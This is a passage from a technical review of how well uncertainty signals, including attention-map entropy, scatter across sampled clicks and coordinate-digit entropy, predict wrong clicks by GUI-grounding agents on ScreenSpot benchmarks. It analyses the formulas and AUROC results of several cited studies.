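*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a method for answering questions about satellite and aerial images. RADAR zooms in only if the attention map passes a "focus test", which can use entropy or the total weight of the top patches. It treats a nearly uniform map as a sign that the model can't find the target. Before the test, RADAR divides the map by another map made with a general prompt about the whole scene. This reduces the weight of patches that attract attention regardless of the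 question, and might also help with attention sinks in screenshots.

None of these adjustments catches map C, because no region other than the wrong icon gets much attention. *SSA* (2025), a paper on how language models learn from examples in a prompt, describes how softmax saturates. Once one token's score is far enough ahead, that token gets almost all the weight, whether or not it is relevant. On a screen with 2,650 patches where all other scores are equal, a lead of 10 gives the top patch 0.89 of the weight, and a lead of 12.5 gives it 0.99. Low entropy therefore means that one patch scored far above the others, which can happen without good evidence for that patch.

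### Two rivals or ten

The choice of formula still matters after grouping. Suppose attention is split equally between two regions in one map and among ten in another, with exactly one correct region in each. A click on one of these regions at random is right 50% of the time in the first map and 10% in the second.

| Measure over regions | Two equal regions | Ten equal regions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 2.30 |
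| Entropy divided by the log of the region count | 1 | 1 |
| Largest share | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Top-two margin | 0 | 0 |
| Squared measure | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Dividing the entropy by the log of the region count shows how evenly the regions share the attention, but it removes the effect of the number of competing regions, which is what matters here. With a single region, it divides zero by zero, so the software needs a special rule for that case.

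Wang and colleagues calculate uncertainty as a weighted sum of this normalised entropy (0.2), the squared measure (0.6) and a version of the top-two margin (0.2). Their margin term is essentially the second region's score divided by the first's. The combined uncertainty is 0.70 for two equal regions and 0.94 for ten, and the whole difference comes from the squared measure.

Their margin term also brings back the effect of size. When there is only one region, the published algorithm sets the term to one minus the region's average weight per patch, with a minimum of 0.1. This would give 0.975 for the correct button in map A above and 0.1 for the wrong icon in map C.

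The measures can also disagree about which map is less certain. Suppose one map has shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has one share of 0.6 and four of 0.1. The first is less certain by margin (0.2 versus 0.5), but the second is less certain by entropy (1.23 versus 0.67). If the shares were accurate probabilities, a click on the top region would be right 60% of the time in both cases, and the largest share would be the only measure needed. The other measures can help only if the shares are inaccurate and the way the remaining attention is divided gives extra information about errors.

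### Comparing scores across models and screens

Two models can have different entropies even if they always click in the same place. Softmax has a temperature, a number that divides the scores before they are turned into weights. Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy unless the scores are all equal, but it leaves the order of the patches unchanged. For example, if two patches have scores that differ by 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At a fifth of the temperature, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the agent still clicks the same patch. An entropy of 0.5 may therefore be high for one model and low for another.

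When a map combines several heads, it also matters whether entropy is measured before or after averaging, since averaging can turn concentrated heads into a split map, as in the earlier "Week" example. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares the image model DINOv2 with a version trained so that its heads specialise. The specialised heads had lower entropy on average, but their averaged map had high entropy because they focused on different parts of the image. Entropy measured after averaging is never lower than the average of the heads' entropies, and the gap between the two shows how much the heads disagree.

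Screen resolution changes entropy even for the same model. Without downscaling, a 3840 by 2160 screenshot has about 10,600 patches, four times as many as a 1920 by 1080 one. If the larger display also doubles the width and height of every element, the button in map A covers 160 patches and its ideal entropy rises from 3.69 to 5.08. Dividing by log N doesn't remove the difference, since the button's normalised entropy is 0.47 on the smaller screen and 0.55 on the larger one. If the elements keep their size in pixels instead, the normalised entropy on the larger screen is 0.40.

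Attention can also become diluted as the number of patches grows, without any new plausible target. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this. Suppose softmax with temperature θ > 0 assigns weights to n items, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores is at most δ. Then every weight a satisfies

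(1/n) exp(−δ/θ) ≤ a ≤ (1/n) exp(δ/θ)

If δ stays fixed as n grows, every weight shrinks towards zero. Veličković and colleagues extend this to whole transformer models, provided that the input tokens come from a finite set, each head attends to all the items through softmax with a temperature above zero, and the other layers are continuous functions. Screenshots arguably meet the first condition, since a patch of digital pixels has a finite, though enormous, number of possible values. But the theorem only guarantees that attention disperses once n is large enough, and 10,600 patches may not be enough.

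The answer depends on δ. When Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, read a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.69 across its heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At the average value and a temperature of 1, no patch could have more than 0.11 of the attention weight on a 2,650-patch screen, or 0.03 on a 10,600-patch screen. At the highest value, the bound is above 1 for both screens, so it doesn't limit the weight. Gemma 2B is a text model, and a head trained to ground clicks could have a much larger δ.

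Suppose one patch scores 10 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. With 2,650 patches, the top patch gets 0.89 of the weight and the entropy is 1.19. With 10,600 patches, it gets 0.68 and the entropy is 3.64, about the same as for the button in map A. The entropy rises even though the click hasn't changed and no competing patch has appeared. Grouping with a relative cut-off removes this effect, because every background patch falls far below the cut-off and only one region remains.

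Dispersion can still coincide with errors. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, and its attention became more diffuse as the sets grew. The experiment doesn't show whether, among sets of the same size, the model was wrong more often when its attention was more diffuse.

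A test that pools a GUI agent's clicks on small and large screens would have the same flaw. Screens with more patches tend to have higher patch entropy, and if they are also harder to click correctly, entropy will seem to predict errors even if it doesn't predict them among screens of the same size. A fair test would compare correct and wrong clicks at the same resolution and on targets of similar size.

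## How well spread predicts a wrong click

The third premise is that competing targets make a wrong click more likely. If so, patch attention should be more spread out on wrong clicks than on correct ones. Nobody appears to have published this test, although it would be easy to run on GUI-Actor. A researcher would save the attention map for each ScreenSpot-Pro task, measure its spread over regions and compute an AUROC against the benchmark's labels. As late as October 2026, *Seg2Click* left confidence-aware click selection to future work.

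*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how well attention spread predicts a wrong click. It compares 27 uncertainty scores on the clicks of four open agents, and reports that a separate score, Attention-Entropy, did worse than the best attention-based scores. The method notes give no formula for Attention-Entropy, so it may cover attention to words as well as to image patches. All four agents write their coordinates as text, so no attention map decides where they click.

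Outside GUIs, *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of patch attention in DINO, an image model that splits each photograph into 196 patches. The researchers showed the model a photograph one square at a time, starting with the square that had drawn the most attention, and counted how many squares it needed to name the object correctly. They expected the model to need fewer squares for photographs with low-entropy attention maps.

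The relationship was in the expected direction but slight. Some photographs with concentrated attention needed several more squares after one had already shown the whole object, and some with diffuse attention needed only a few. Dallain and colleagues write that this contradicts their initial intuition that entropy would be a reliable predictor. The result is only weak evidence about GUI agents, because DINO isn't trained to direct its attention to a named target, and the number of squares is a different outcome from whether a click is correct. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the entropy of an attention map predicts errors.

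### The scatter of repeated clicks

Wang and colleagues tested sampled-click dispersion on ScreenSpot-Pro with six agents. They sampled ten clicks per task at a temperature of 1 and calculated their score, which combines entropy, a squared measure and a margin term over regions. They compared it with the average probability the agent gave to the tokens it wrote. They list no token-probability result for the two GUI-Actor versions, which don't write coordinates.

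| Agent | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, sampled-click dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | – | 0.816 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | – | 0.779 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.698 | 0.753 |
| GTA1-7B | 0.611 | 0.634 |

Dispersion beat token probability on all four agents where both were available, by 0.02 to 0.05.

These figures depend on which click counts as the agent's answer. Wang and colleagues picked one of the ten samples at random and checked whether that click was correct. An agent in use would more likely make its greedy click, which comes from choosing the most probable token at each step. Suppose six of the ten samples land on the target and the other four land in four different places. A random pick would be wrong 40% of the time, while the greedy click would probably be right. Picking at random therefore links spread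 to errors partly by arithmetic, because clicks scattered across different places can't all be on the target.

This may not matter much in practice. Kumar and colleagues scored the greedy clicks of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the same benchmark, and their best measure of agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.814. Wang and colleagues found a close value, 0.802, for the same agent with random picks. The two scores use different formulas, though, so the comparison is only rough evidence.

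Temperature has a larger effect. On Holo1.5-3B, the AUROC of the combined score rose from 0.682 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.722 at 0.5, 0.758 at 0.7 and 0.806 at 1. The combined score therefore beat this agent's token probability (0.758) only at a temperature of 1. At low temperatures the ten clicks tend to coincide, which leaves little scatter to measure. Some of the rise might also come from picking the click at random, because a higher temperature makes the picked click more erratic.

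A lack of variety could explain the poor result for GTA1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is less informative for agents whose samples hardly vary. If GTA1's ten clicks usually form a single region, the entropy and the squared measure are both zero on most screens and can't rank them. On GTA1, each of these two measures had an AUROC of 0.592. For a score that only separates split samples from unsplit ones, the AUROC is

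0.5 + (share of wrong clicks with a split − share of correct clicks with a split) / 2

An AUROC of 0.592 would then mean that splits were about 18 percentage points more common among wrong clicks than among correct ones. Many wrong clicks could still occur without a split.

### What the GUI-Actor result measures

GUI-Actor is the only one of these agents whose click comes from an attention map, so its result is the most relevant to attention spread. But Wang and colleagues don't explain how they got ten different clicks from it. GUI-Actor's action head always produces the same map when given the same vector for the special marker.

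The ten clicks could have been randomized in at least two ways. One is to sample the text that the model writes before the marker, which could change the marker's vector and therefore the attention map. The score would then measure how far the click moves from one map to the next, which the spread of a single map doesn't measure. The other is to keep the map fixed and draw patches from it at random, in proportion to their weights. The ten clicks would then be a small sample from the attention map itself, and the AUROC of 0.816 would be close to a direct test of attention spread. Wang and colleagues describe their sampling as stochastic decoding, which fits random text better but doesn't establish which method they used.

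Of the three parts of the score, the squared measure alone had an AUROC of 0.789 on GUI-Actor-2VL and the entropy had 0.773, but the margin term had 0.484, slightly worse than chance.

A likely cause, which Wang and colleagues don't test, is that the margin term is set to one minus the average share per patch when there is only one region. If the ten clicks fall on four adjacent patches of one button, the average share is 0.25, so the margin term is 0.75. If seven clicks fall on one icon and three on another, each one patch in size, the term is 1 − (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.43.

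| Measure | One button, four patches | Two icons, 7-to-3 split |
|---|---|---|
| Margin term | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Normalised entropy | 0 | 0.88 |
| Squared measure | 0 | 0.42 |
| Combined score | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The margin term wrongly scores the single button as less certain because, like patch entropy, it does not distinguish a wide target from competing targets. The other two measures and the combined score order the cases correctly.

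This would also explain why the margin term helps when combined with entropy, although it is useless alone. On GUI-Actor-2VL, entropy and margin together had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.773 for entropy alone. Once entropy has separated single regions from splits, the margin term only affects the order within each group. Among single regions, it measures how tightly the clicks cluster. On GTA1, where most cases may be single regions, the margin term was the best of the three measures, with an AUROC of 0.623.

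### Agreement as a way to choose the click

*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between samples to pick the click rather than to judge it. Its method, GUI-RC, samples 64 answers at a temperature of 0.5. Each answer adds one vote to every pixel inside its predicted box or, if the model writes a point, inside a 50-pixel square around it. GUI-RC then selects the largest area with the most votes.

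Choosing the area of greatest agreement instead of the greedy answer raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 19.8% to 24.0%. So on at least 4% of the screens, the greedy answer was wrong but the area of greatest agreement was right. The gain was much smaller for UGround-V1-7B (31.5% to 31.6%), and InternVL3-8B got slightly worse (13.3% to 12.5%). Du and colleagues found larger gains for models that predict boxes than for models that predict points. They suggest this is because a fixed square poorly approximates the area that a predicted point represents.

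These gains show that agreement helps locate the target. Du and colleagues compare possible clicks on the same screen and report no AUROC, so their results don't show whether screens with less agreement have more errors.

Du and colleagues also trained models to agree with their own samples, without giving them the correct answers. On ScreenSpot-v2, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 80.1% to 85.1%. The training concentrates the model's predictions, so they doubled the sampling temperature to 1 when they applied GUI-RC to the trained models. The training could also make dispersion a less reliable sign of a wrong click, even as accuracy improves. The reward pulls samples towards the place where most of them already land, whether or not the target is there, so the remaining errors could be ones on which all the samples agree.

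### Uncertainty over the coordinate digits

An agent that writes coordinates doesn't need repeated samples to show uncertainty, because a single answer is enough to calculate its coordinate-token entropy. The weighted version that Li and colleagues propose is called PACE (Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy). If Hₖ is the entropy at digit k and vₖ is the digit's place value (100, 10 or 1), then

confidence = −Σₖ vₖHₖ / Σₖ vₖ

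where the sums cover the digits of both coordinates. The hundreds digits get about 90% of the weight, the tens 9% and the units 1%.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of the weights with two clicks that EvoCUA-8B made in Stata, a statistics program. The correct click had an entropy of 2.29 nats in a units digit, almost the maximum for ten digits, but only 0.19 in the hundreds digit. The wrong click had 2.06 in the hundreds digit and 0.27 in the units digit. With equal weights, the correct click has a higher average entropy (1.41) than the wrong one (0.92), when it should be lower. With PACE's weights, the averages are 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one.

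Digit entropy can reflect competition between targets, but imperfectly. If the model's probability is split between buttons at x = 250 and x = 650, the hundreds digit will be uncertain. If the buttons are at x = 210 and x = 260, the split appears only in the tens digit, which has a tenth of the weight. A single button at x = 300 can also look like two, because 299 and 301 start with different digits even though they are only two units apart.

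Li and colleagues compared PACE with twelve other scores on three agents. All the scores had to predict whether the greedy click was correct. These are some of the AUROC results on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled clicks, entropy over regions | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Sampled clicks, combined score | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Entropy of all written tokens | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
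| Entropy of coordinate digits, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

PACE needs one run of the model, while the sampled-click scores need ten more answers. PACE also beat the Peak Sharpness Score, which uses only the gap between the two most likely candidates for each digit. The comparison includes no attention-based score.

The weighting adds only 0.01 to 0.03 to the AUROC. For EvoCUA, the 95% confidence interval of the gain runs from −0.007 to 0.026, so there may be no gain. Computing entropy over only the coordinate digits adds more than the weighting does for EvoCUA and UGround, but not for MAI-UI, where equal-weight digit entropy did slightly worse than the entropy of the whole response.

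Li and colleagues grouped the wrong clicks by how far they missed and compared each group with all the correct clicks. The results are the best evidence that this kind of uncertainty is related to clicking the wrong element.

| Wrong clicks | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 pixels off | 0.789 | 0.706 | 0.779 |
| At least 150 pixels off | 0.920 | 0.876 | 0.950 |

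A click far from the target often lands on another element, as would happen if the two were competing for the agent's attention. A near miss can happen without a competing element, for example when the agent clicks just outside a small icon. Part of the difference in performance between distant and near errors comes from PACE's weights, which favour large displacements by design. But the equal-weight entropy also did better on distant errors than on near ones for all three agents.

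PACE was less successful on the easier benchmark, ScreenSpot-v2. Its AUROC was lower there for all eight agents Li and colleagues tested, falling from 0.84 to 0.75 on average. For MAI-UI, which is right 94.5% of the time on ScreenSpot-v2, the AUROC was only 0.596. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on about 70 wrong clicks at most, but it suggests that digit entropy could be much less useful for an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

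PACE's ScreenSpot-Pro results may also not cover all 1,581 tasks. Li and colleagues give EvoCUA's accuracy as 35.2%, but they also report that the most confident half of its clicks were right 81.0% of the time, which would make its overall accuracy at least 40.5%. EvoCUA's highest reported AUARC, 0.879, is also too high for the stated accuracy. An agent with accuracy a and a perfect ranking has an AUARC of about a(1 − ln a), so 0.879 implies an accuracy of at least about 55%. For MAI-UI, the same calculation gives at least about 61%, but the stated accuracy is 49.4%.

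The probable reason is that the ranking results leave out some answers. Li and colleagues' three-digit analysis includes only predictions in which both coordinates consist of exactly three separate digit tokens. If answers in other formats are wrong more often, the remaining set is easier, and the AUROC of 0.857 may not hold for all of EvoCUA's answers. Combining that AUROC with the 35.2% accuracy, for example to estimate how many errors a threshold would catch, would also be a mistake.

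Other work supports the link between token uncertainty and errors, but less precisely. *Entropy-Aware GUI Grounding*, a workshop paper, reports that the entropy of output tokens correlates strongly with failures, although its abstract gives no coefficient. *AutoFocus* relies on the same link when it turns the uncertainty of each coordinate into a map of likely positions. Both papers use this uncertainty to improve accuracy but, as with GUI-RC, better accuracy doesn't show how well the uncertainty separates right clicks from wrong ones.

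### The signals side by side

Kumar and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, because they apply all their scores to the same greedy clicks. Their four agents and four datasets make 16 combinations. For each one, they report the best score of each type. These are the AUROC results on ScreenSpot-Pro for four of the types:

| Agent | Token probabilities | Sampled clicks | Attention | Hidden states |
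|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.804 | 0.505 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.780 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.877 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.780 | 0.637 | 0.779 | 0.881 |

The scores in the attention column don't measure how widely attention spreads over the screen, although the best one in each of the 16 combinations had an AUROC between 0.693 and 0.846. Focus, the best attention-based score for the first three agents, penalizes each written token for being improbable, then passes that penalty on to later tokens that attend to it. It therefore depends mainly on token probability, and attention only determines how the penalties add up. UQAC, the best for POINTS-GUI-G, also passes token probabilities along a chain of attention. It uses only the heads with the lowest entropy, so it discards heads with diffuse attention instead of treating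 them as a sign that the click may be wrong.

Combining token probabilities with attention adds little on this benchmark. Compared with the best score based on token probabilities alone, the attention-based score was 0.03 worse for one agent, 0.03 better for another and about equal for the other two. These results don't suggest that attention contains much extra information about errors, though a measure of patch spread might capture something that Focus and UQAC ignore.

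Sampled clicks gave the least consistent results. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they were no better than chance on ScreenSpot-Pro but reached 0.776 on OSWorld-G, a set of desktop tasks. Kumar and colleagues drew only five samples per task, which they consider too few to measure spatial dispersion reliably, so ten samples may do better than the table shows.

Attention isn't available from closed models, and token probabilities weren't available in this comparison, so sampling is still the main way to measure spread in these models. Kumar and colleagues counted how many separate groups the five sampled clicks formed. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this count predicted wrong clicks with an AUROC of 0.702 for GPT-5.4, 0.684 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.733 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ScreenSpot-v2, the figures were 0.678, 0.507 and 0.557. Newer models have replaced all three, and nobody appears to have published the same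 test on them.

For all four agents, the best-performing score in the table was based on hidden states, the vectors that the model computes internally. To produce such scores, researchers train a small classifier, or fit a statistical model of the vectors, using clicks already labelled as right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues used 20% of each dataset for this, or about 316 tasks on ScreenSpot-Pro. Hidden states evidently contain more information about the model's errors than the scatter of its clicks does. But the comparison favours hidden states, because the other three types of score mostly need no labelled clicks to rank predictions.

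### Competition or difficulty

A good AUROC supports the third premise only if spread rises because targets compete. Spread might instead rise because a target is small or hard to recognise, even if nothing else on the screen resembles it.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, a score can easily beat chance just by tracking how hard the target is. The 7-billion-parameter GUI-Actor, for example, hits text targets far more often than icons. A score could simply rate clicks on text targets as more likely to be correct, without using the attention map or the click position. By the counts in the first section, text targets make up 85% of this agent's correct clicks and 46% of its wrong ones, so that score's AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.85 − 0.46)/2, or about 0.69. The 0.816 that Wang and colleagues report for the same agent is clearly better, but it is only about 0.12 above this crude rule, compared with 0.32 above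 chance.

Someone who only wants to avoid wrong clicks may not care why the score drops. If icons are risky, a score that drops when the target is an icon is a useful warning. But a score that works mainly because it is lower for icons will do worse in an application where every target is an icon, because it will no longer separate the risky clicks from the rest.

Wang et al., Li et al. and Kumar et al. all pool text and icons in their main AUROC results. Separate AUROCs for text and icons would test the premise better. Kumar et al. have released their agents' clicks, labels and uncertainty scores, so others could run this analysis for sampled clicks and token probabilities. To do the same for patch attention, someone would first have to run GUI-Actor or a similar agent and save its attention maps.

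## Wrong clicks made with concentrated attention

If an agent acts whenever its attention is concentrated, it will carry out every wrong click it makes in that state. Such clicks should be rare if the fourth premise holds, that few wrong clicks occur without competing targets. Suppose a share f of the wrong clicks have the same distribution of spread as the correct ones, and all the other wrong clicks have greater spread than any correct click. The AUROC is then 1 − f/2, which is 0.90 if a fifth of the wrong clicks are of the first kind and 0.75 if half are.

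Most studies that sort wrong clicks by cause use agents that write coordinates, and they don't record patch attention. They can show how often a rival element was involved, but not how spread out the attention was.

### Near misses and wrong elements

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, scattered icons at random over Windows wallpapers and asked two small agents, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, to find one of them. They knew the box around every icon, so they could sort each click by applying these rules in order, with a fixed distance τ:

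1. A click inside the target's box is correct.
2. A click within τ of the target's box is a "biased hallucination".
3. A click within τ of another icon's box is a "misleading hallucination".
4. Any other click is a "confusion hallucination".

In this test, 59.1% of clicks were correct and 1.4% were confusion hallucinations. Biased and misleading hallucinations each made up about 20% of clicks, or nearly half of the errors.

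A spread score would probably miss most biased hallucinations. The agent seems to have found the right icon and clicked just outside it, so an attention map grouped into regions would show only one region. The score is meant to catch misleading hallucinations, but it can do so only if the right icon also drew some attention. If the wrong icon got nearly all of it, the map would look as concentrated as the map for a correct click. Confusion hallucinations might produce a diffuse map, which patch entropy would detect, but they were rare.

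The sorting is approximate. A click on a neighbouring icon counts as biased if it is within τ of the target, so the biased group can include clicks where the model confused the two icons. On a crowded screen, even a random click may land near an icon, so a click classed as a misleading hallucination was not necessarily drawn to that icon.

Near misses are also common on real screenshots. On the original ScreenSpot, ShowUI-2B clicked correctly 75.9% of the time and missed by a relative distance of less than 0.05 another 8.6% of the time. These near misses made up 36% of its errors, while about a quarter of its errors were misses of 0.30 or more.

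### The Peak Sharpness Score

Tao and colleagues expected a confident agent's scores for the possible digits to peak at one digit and fall off on either side. An agent that writes 6, for example, should also give fairly high scores to 5 and 7 and a low score to 1. Their Peak Sharpness Score (PSS) is meant to measure this pattern at the digit that mostly determines each coordinate, such as the 7 in 0.71.

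Let v₀ to v₉ be the model's values for the ten digits, p the digit with the highest value, and m that value. The score uses the average slope from 0 up to p and the average slope from p down to 9:

w = (p · |a_left| + (9 − p) · |a_right|) / 9

PSS = 4.5 · w · m

The steps on each side of the peak add up to the difference between its two ends, so the digits in between cancel out. For any peak from 1 to 8, the formula reduces to

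PSS = m · (m − (v₀ + v₉)/2)

The published formula therefore depends only on the highest value and the values for the digits 0 and 9, so it doesn't measure whether the values form a hill. The reported averages are all between 0.25 and 0.66, which suggests that the values are probabilities or something on a similar scale. If the probabilities are 0.6 for 6 and 0.2 each for 5 and 7, PSS is 0.36. PSS is also 0.36 if they are 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 7, which could reflect a choice between two distant buttons. Li and colleagues compared PACE with a version based on the gap between the two most likely candidates. That version would distinguish these two cases.

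When the most likely digit is 0 or 9, PSS uses a separate formula that gives a completely certain digit a score of 0.22 instead of 1. PSS therefore mostly measures the top digit's probability, with a penalty for some positions on the screen.

On ScreenSpot, which has no boxes for elements other than the target, Tao and colleagues combined misleading and confusion hallucinations into one group. These are the average scores:

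| Agent | Correct | Biased | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The standard deviations are about 0.3, so the groups overlap heavily. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC for detecting the other errors would be about 0.66 for ShowUI and 0.76 for UGround, but only 0.54 and 0.58 for detecting biased hallucinations. Tao and colleagues found no significant difference between biased and correct clicks, although a modest difference could still exist.

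Perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable an output is under the model, gave a similar order in the icon test. It was 1.12 for correct clicks, 1.17 for biased hallucinations, 1.30 for misleading ones and 1.33 for confusion.

In Li and colleagues' tests, PACE could detect near misses, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.79 for misses of under 50 pixels. Attention spread may do worse than digit entropy on these clicks, because digit entropy can reflect uncertainty of a few pixels, while an attention map made of 28-pixel patches often can't.

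### Errors that repeat

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *BAMI*, looked for the causes of 50 wrong clicks that TianXi-Action-7B made on ScreenSpot-Pro. For each one, they hid random parts of the screenshot 300 times and mapped where the model's answers landed. The randomness here comes from changes to the image, whereas in sampled-click dispersion it comes from the model's choice of tokens.

| Cause | Wrong clicks | Description |
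|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity bias | 27 (54%) | Similar regions or misleading meanings distracted the model |
| Precision bias | 10 (20%) | The model found the target but was consistently off to one side |
| Knowledge gap | 7 (14%) | The model didn't recognise the target |
| Other | 6 (12%) | No clear pattern |

Ambiguity bias was the most common error, and it is the kind that the argument for using spread relies on. Precision bias involves no competing target and repeatedly produces the same miss. With only 50 clicks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 40% to 67% for ambiguity bias and 11% to 33% for precision bias.

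Even an ambiguity error may not show up as spread in a single attention map. The occlusion test hides part of the screen, which sometimes covers the model's first choice and reveals its second. On the full screenshot, the first choice could have nearly all the attention. The test is also too slow to run before each click, since one screenshot takes up to 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different cause for ambiguity bias. Training on written digits penalises a wrong hundreds digit no more than a wrong units digit. If the correct coordinate is 789, then 189 has one wrong digit but is 600 pixels away, while 801 has three wrong digits and is 12 pixels away. If this were the main cause, wrong clicks would tend to share digits with the correct coordinate, whether or not they landed on a similar-looking element. An agent that clicks from an attention map writes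 no digits, so it wouldn't make errors for this reason.

BAMI tries to correct both biases without retraining the model. To reduce precision bias, it crops the screenshot around the model's first answer and asks again. To reduce ambiguity bias, it masks the box that the model chose, asks for another one, and has GPT-5 pick among the two or three candidates. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 51.9% to 55.2% with cropping alone, to 54.3% with candidate selection alone, and to 57.8% with both.

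If the 50 errors are typical, ambiguity bias lowers this agent's accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and choosing among candidates recovers only 2.4 of them. Either GPT-5 often picks the wrong candidate, or the right element often isn't among the candidates. In the second case, the right element may have drawn little attention, so spread would be a poor signal of the error.

*GUI-Actor* reports that its hit rate rises substantially when any of its top three predictions can count, so the attention map often ranks the right element second or third. This is evidence that rival elements are often present, although an element can rank third with almost no weight.

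In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues report a clear case of errors with no competing target. They showed UI-TARS-1.5-7B a plain grey image with one coloured square, exactly one patch in size, and told it to click the square. Over 1,445 images, it clicked the square 413 times (28.6%) and the patch directly below it 837 times (57.9%). The model gave high probability to the coordinate digits it produced even when they were wrong, so repeated samples would probably give the same wrong location.

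The model's hidden states contained better information than its answer. Around layer 14, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on these states) could locate the square to within 10 pixels on average. In later layers, a similar probe could tell whether the click would land one patch too low, with 80% accuracy when both outcomes counted equally (chance is 50%). Neo and colleagues didn't report where the attention was. If it was on the square, its spread would have been low even though the click was wrong. This can't happen in the same way when the click comes directly from the attention map.

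They suggest that the model learned the downward shift from real interfaces, where the clickable part is often below the most noticeable one. They haven't tested this explanation or whether the shift occurs on real screens. If it does, a click aimed at the centre of a target would miss whenever the target is less than 56 pixels tall.

### When the target isn't on the screen

An instruction can refer to something that isn't on the screen, perhaps because a page hasn't finished loading or the agent misjudged its next step. The softmax weights still sum to one, so the model has to attend to something else.

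Suppose a screen has 2,650 patches. The target's patch scores 20, a lookalike's patch scores 12, and the rest score 0. The target gets more than 0.999 of the attention. If the target disappears and its patch's score falls to 0, the lookalike gets 0.98 of the attention. The entropy rises from 0.003 to 0.21, still far below the 3.69 of a correct map on a 40-patch button. If there is no lookalike either, the map is uniform, and a check for diffuse attention would catch the error.

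The drop in the highest raw score from 20 to 12 is a warning that softmax removes. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention map. For the same reason, GUI-Actor's attention loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores. The highest raw score would be a useful warning only if that level happened to be stable across screens.

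Adding screenshots without a target to the training data wouldn't fix GUI-Actor's attention map. The ideal map p gives weight only to patches that overlap the target's box. With no box, every pᵢ is zero, so every term of the attention loss, pᵢ log(pᵢ/aᵢ), is zero wherever the model attends. The model could still learn to write a refusal instead of the marker that triggers a click, because a separate part of the loss trains its text.

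BAMI relies on a model's tendency to return a box even when the target is absent. It masks the model's first box and requires a second one for the same instruction, but if the first box was right, the mask has removed the target.

Standard accuracy scores don't measure whether an agent would refuse. In *Look Where You’re Told*, Kim, Chen and colleagues tested attention-based agents on the 564 tasks of OSWorld-G. They report results for text matching, element recognition, layout understanding and fine manipulation, but no refusal rate. They count an answer as correct only if the point falls inside the target's box, so a refusal can't earn credit.

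### Correct clicks with spread-out attention

The opposite error is a needless warning about a correct click. Large elements can cause this when the score is patch entropy, as the three-map example showed. Grouping patches into regions removes most of that effect, but it doesn't help when the screen has two valid targets.

In GUI-Actor's "check shopping cart" example, the attention map includes both the words and the icon, and clicking either would work. If attention is split equally between them, the entropy over regions is 0.69, the same as for an equal split between a right and a wrong button, so the agent would pause unnecessarily. A verifier that checks each region separately could accept both.

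Attention can also spread because the model is using context. To find the checkbox beside "Remember me", an agent needs the label as well as the box. Training like GUI-Actor's pushes the attention map towards the box alone, but an ordinary attention head may divide its weight between the label and the box even when the click is correct.

Diffuse attention can accompany good results, as Tabib, Bayzid and Rahman (2026) found in *DeCoDrift*. They studied how the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object after a prompt such as a point or a box, followed mitochondria through successive microscope slices of rat brain. When the prompts were anchored to the true outlines, higher attention entropy, meaning more diffuse attention, had a correlation of 0.967 with better results across slices. They conclude that entropy has "no universally correct direction", because concentrated attention can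 be fixed on the wrong object and diffuse attention can reflect useful context.

The correlation rests on averages from only eight slices. When the model generated its own prompts from its earlier outlines, none of the slice averages correlated significantly with quality, and the correlations Tabib and colleagues report for individual outlines were significant but below 0.10. Larger objects might also have higher entropy and better outlines. The result is still a reason to check the direction of the relationship on each new agent before assuming that low entropy means a safe click.

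### Training for sharper attention

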